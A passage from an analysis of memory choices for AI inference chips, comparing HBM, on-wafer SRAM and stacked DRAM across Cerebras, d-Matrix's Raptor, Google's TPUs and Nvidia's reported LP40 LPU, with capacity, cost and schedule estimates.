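Most makers of AI processors still use HBM, mainly for its capacity. Xie and colleagues compare the 44 GB on a Cerebras wafer with the 288 GB that eight HBM stacks give a single GPU package. Stacked DRAM narrows this gap but doesn't close it. A Raptor rack would have 2.3 TB, about a ninth of the HBM in Nvidia's NVL72 rack.

Google has gone further in this direction. It can connect 1,152 TPU 8i chips with a total of 331.8 TB of HBM, according to *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Activant Capital. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight would take up 0.3% of that memory, leaving nearly all the rest for KV caches. This much memory suits a service with many users better than one that sells the fastest possible tokens.

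In January 2026, Ralph Wittig of AMD Research said in slides published by Stanford (2026) that HBM is the norm for data centres and, though expensive, the best choice for total cost of ownership. He also said that HBM's current organisation is reaching its limits and that moving data can account for up to 90% of HBM's power. But HBM is still improving. Nvidia says its custom version will use 15% less power than standard HBM4E.

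SRAM alone also remains workable. Cerebras says that SRAM "already scales economically" to the largest models. Before adding any DRAM, it aims to reach 5,000 tokens a second per user with CS-5 on models with several trillion weights. It also plans to pair its wafers with AMD GPUs, much as Nvidia pairs LPUs with its own GPUs.

But an SRAM system of this size is expensive. Xie and colleagues estimate the parts for one CS-3 system and its supporting server at $450,000, so 59 of them would cost about $27 million. TSMC charges only about $20,000 for the processor wafer, before extra masks. Most of the money goes on power delivery, cooling and other equipment around the wafer, and denser memory would let an operator buy less of that equipment.

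### What follows for the LPU

d-Matrix began its work on stacked DRAM by 2023 and Cerebras in 2024, before Nvidia's deal with Groq and before SemiAnalysis described the LP40. They can't have been copying Nvidia's reported plan. Both ran into the same lack of SRAM and chose the same remedy, which makes it more likely that Nvidia's engineers have at least considered it. IT之家 mentioned CS-6 alongside its story about the LPU, but a competitor's plan isn't evidence of what Nvidia has decided.

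Instead of putting DRAM on the LPU, Nvidia can keep dividing models between GPUs and SRAM-based LPUs, as it does now. It can also use d-Matrix's Raptor, which will go into Nvidia's rack design under the two companies' partnership. Raptor can handle decode there while Vera Rubin GPUs process the prompts, so Nvidia could offer customers a system with stacked DRAM before the LP40 exists. The announced partnership covers links, networking and racks, so it doesn't show that Nvidia wants the same memory for its LPU.

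Judging by competitors' schedules, 2028 looks ambitious for a project still under review in October 2026. d-Matrix will have taken more than four years to get from the start of its test chip to the first racks, and Cerebras will probably need at least as long. Nvidia has more money and closer ties to suppliers, but an LP40 with stacked DRAM would be much easier to finish by 2028 if Groq had started the work before the deal.

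Neither competitor has shown stacked DRAM working with an LPU's fixed timing across hundreds of chips. If d-Matrix keeps to its schedule, it should be possible to measure Raptor's bandwidth, temperature and yield at full size in 2027. Those measurements can answer some of the physical questions, but probably too late to change the basic design of a chip due in 2028.
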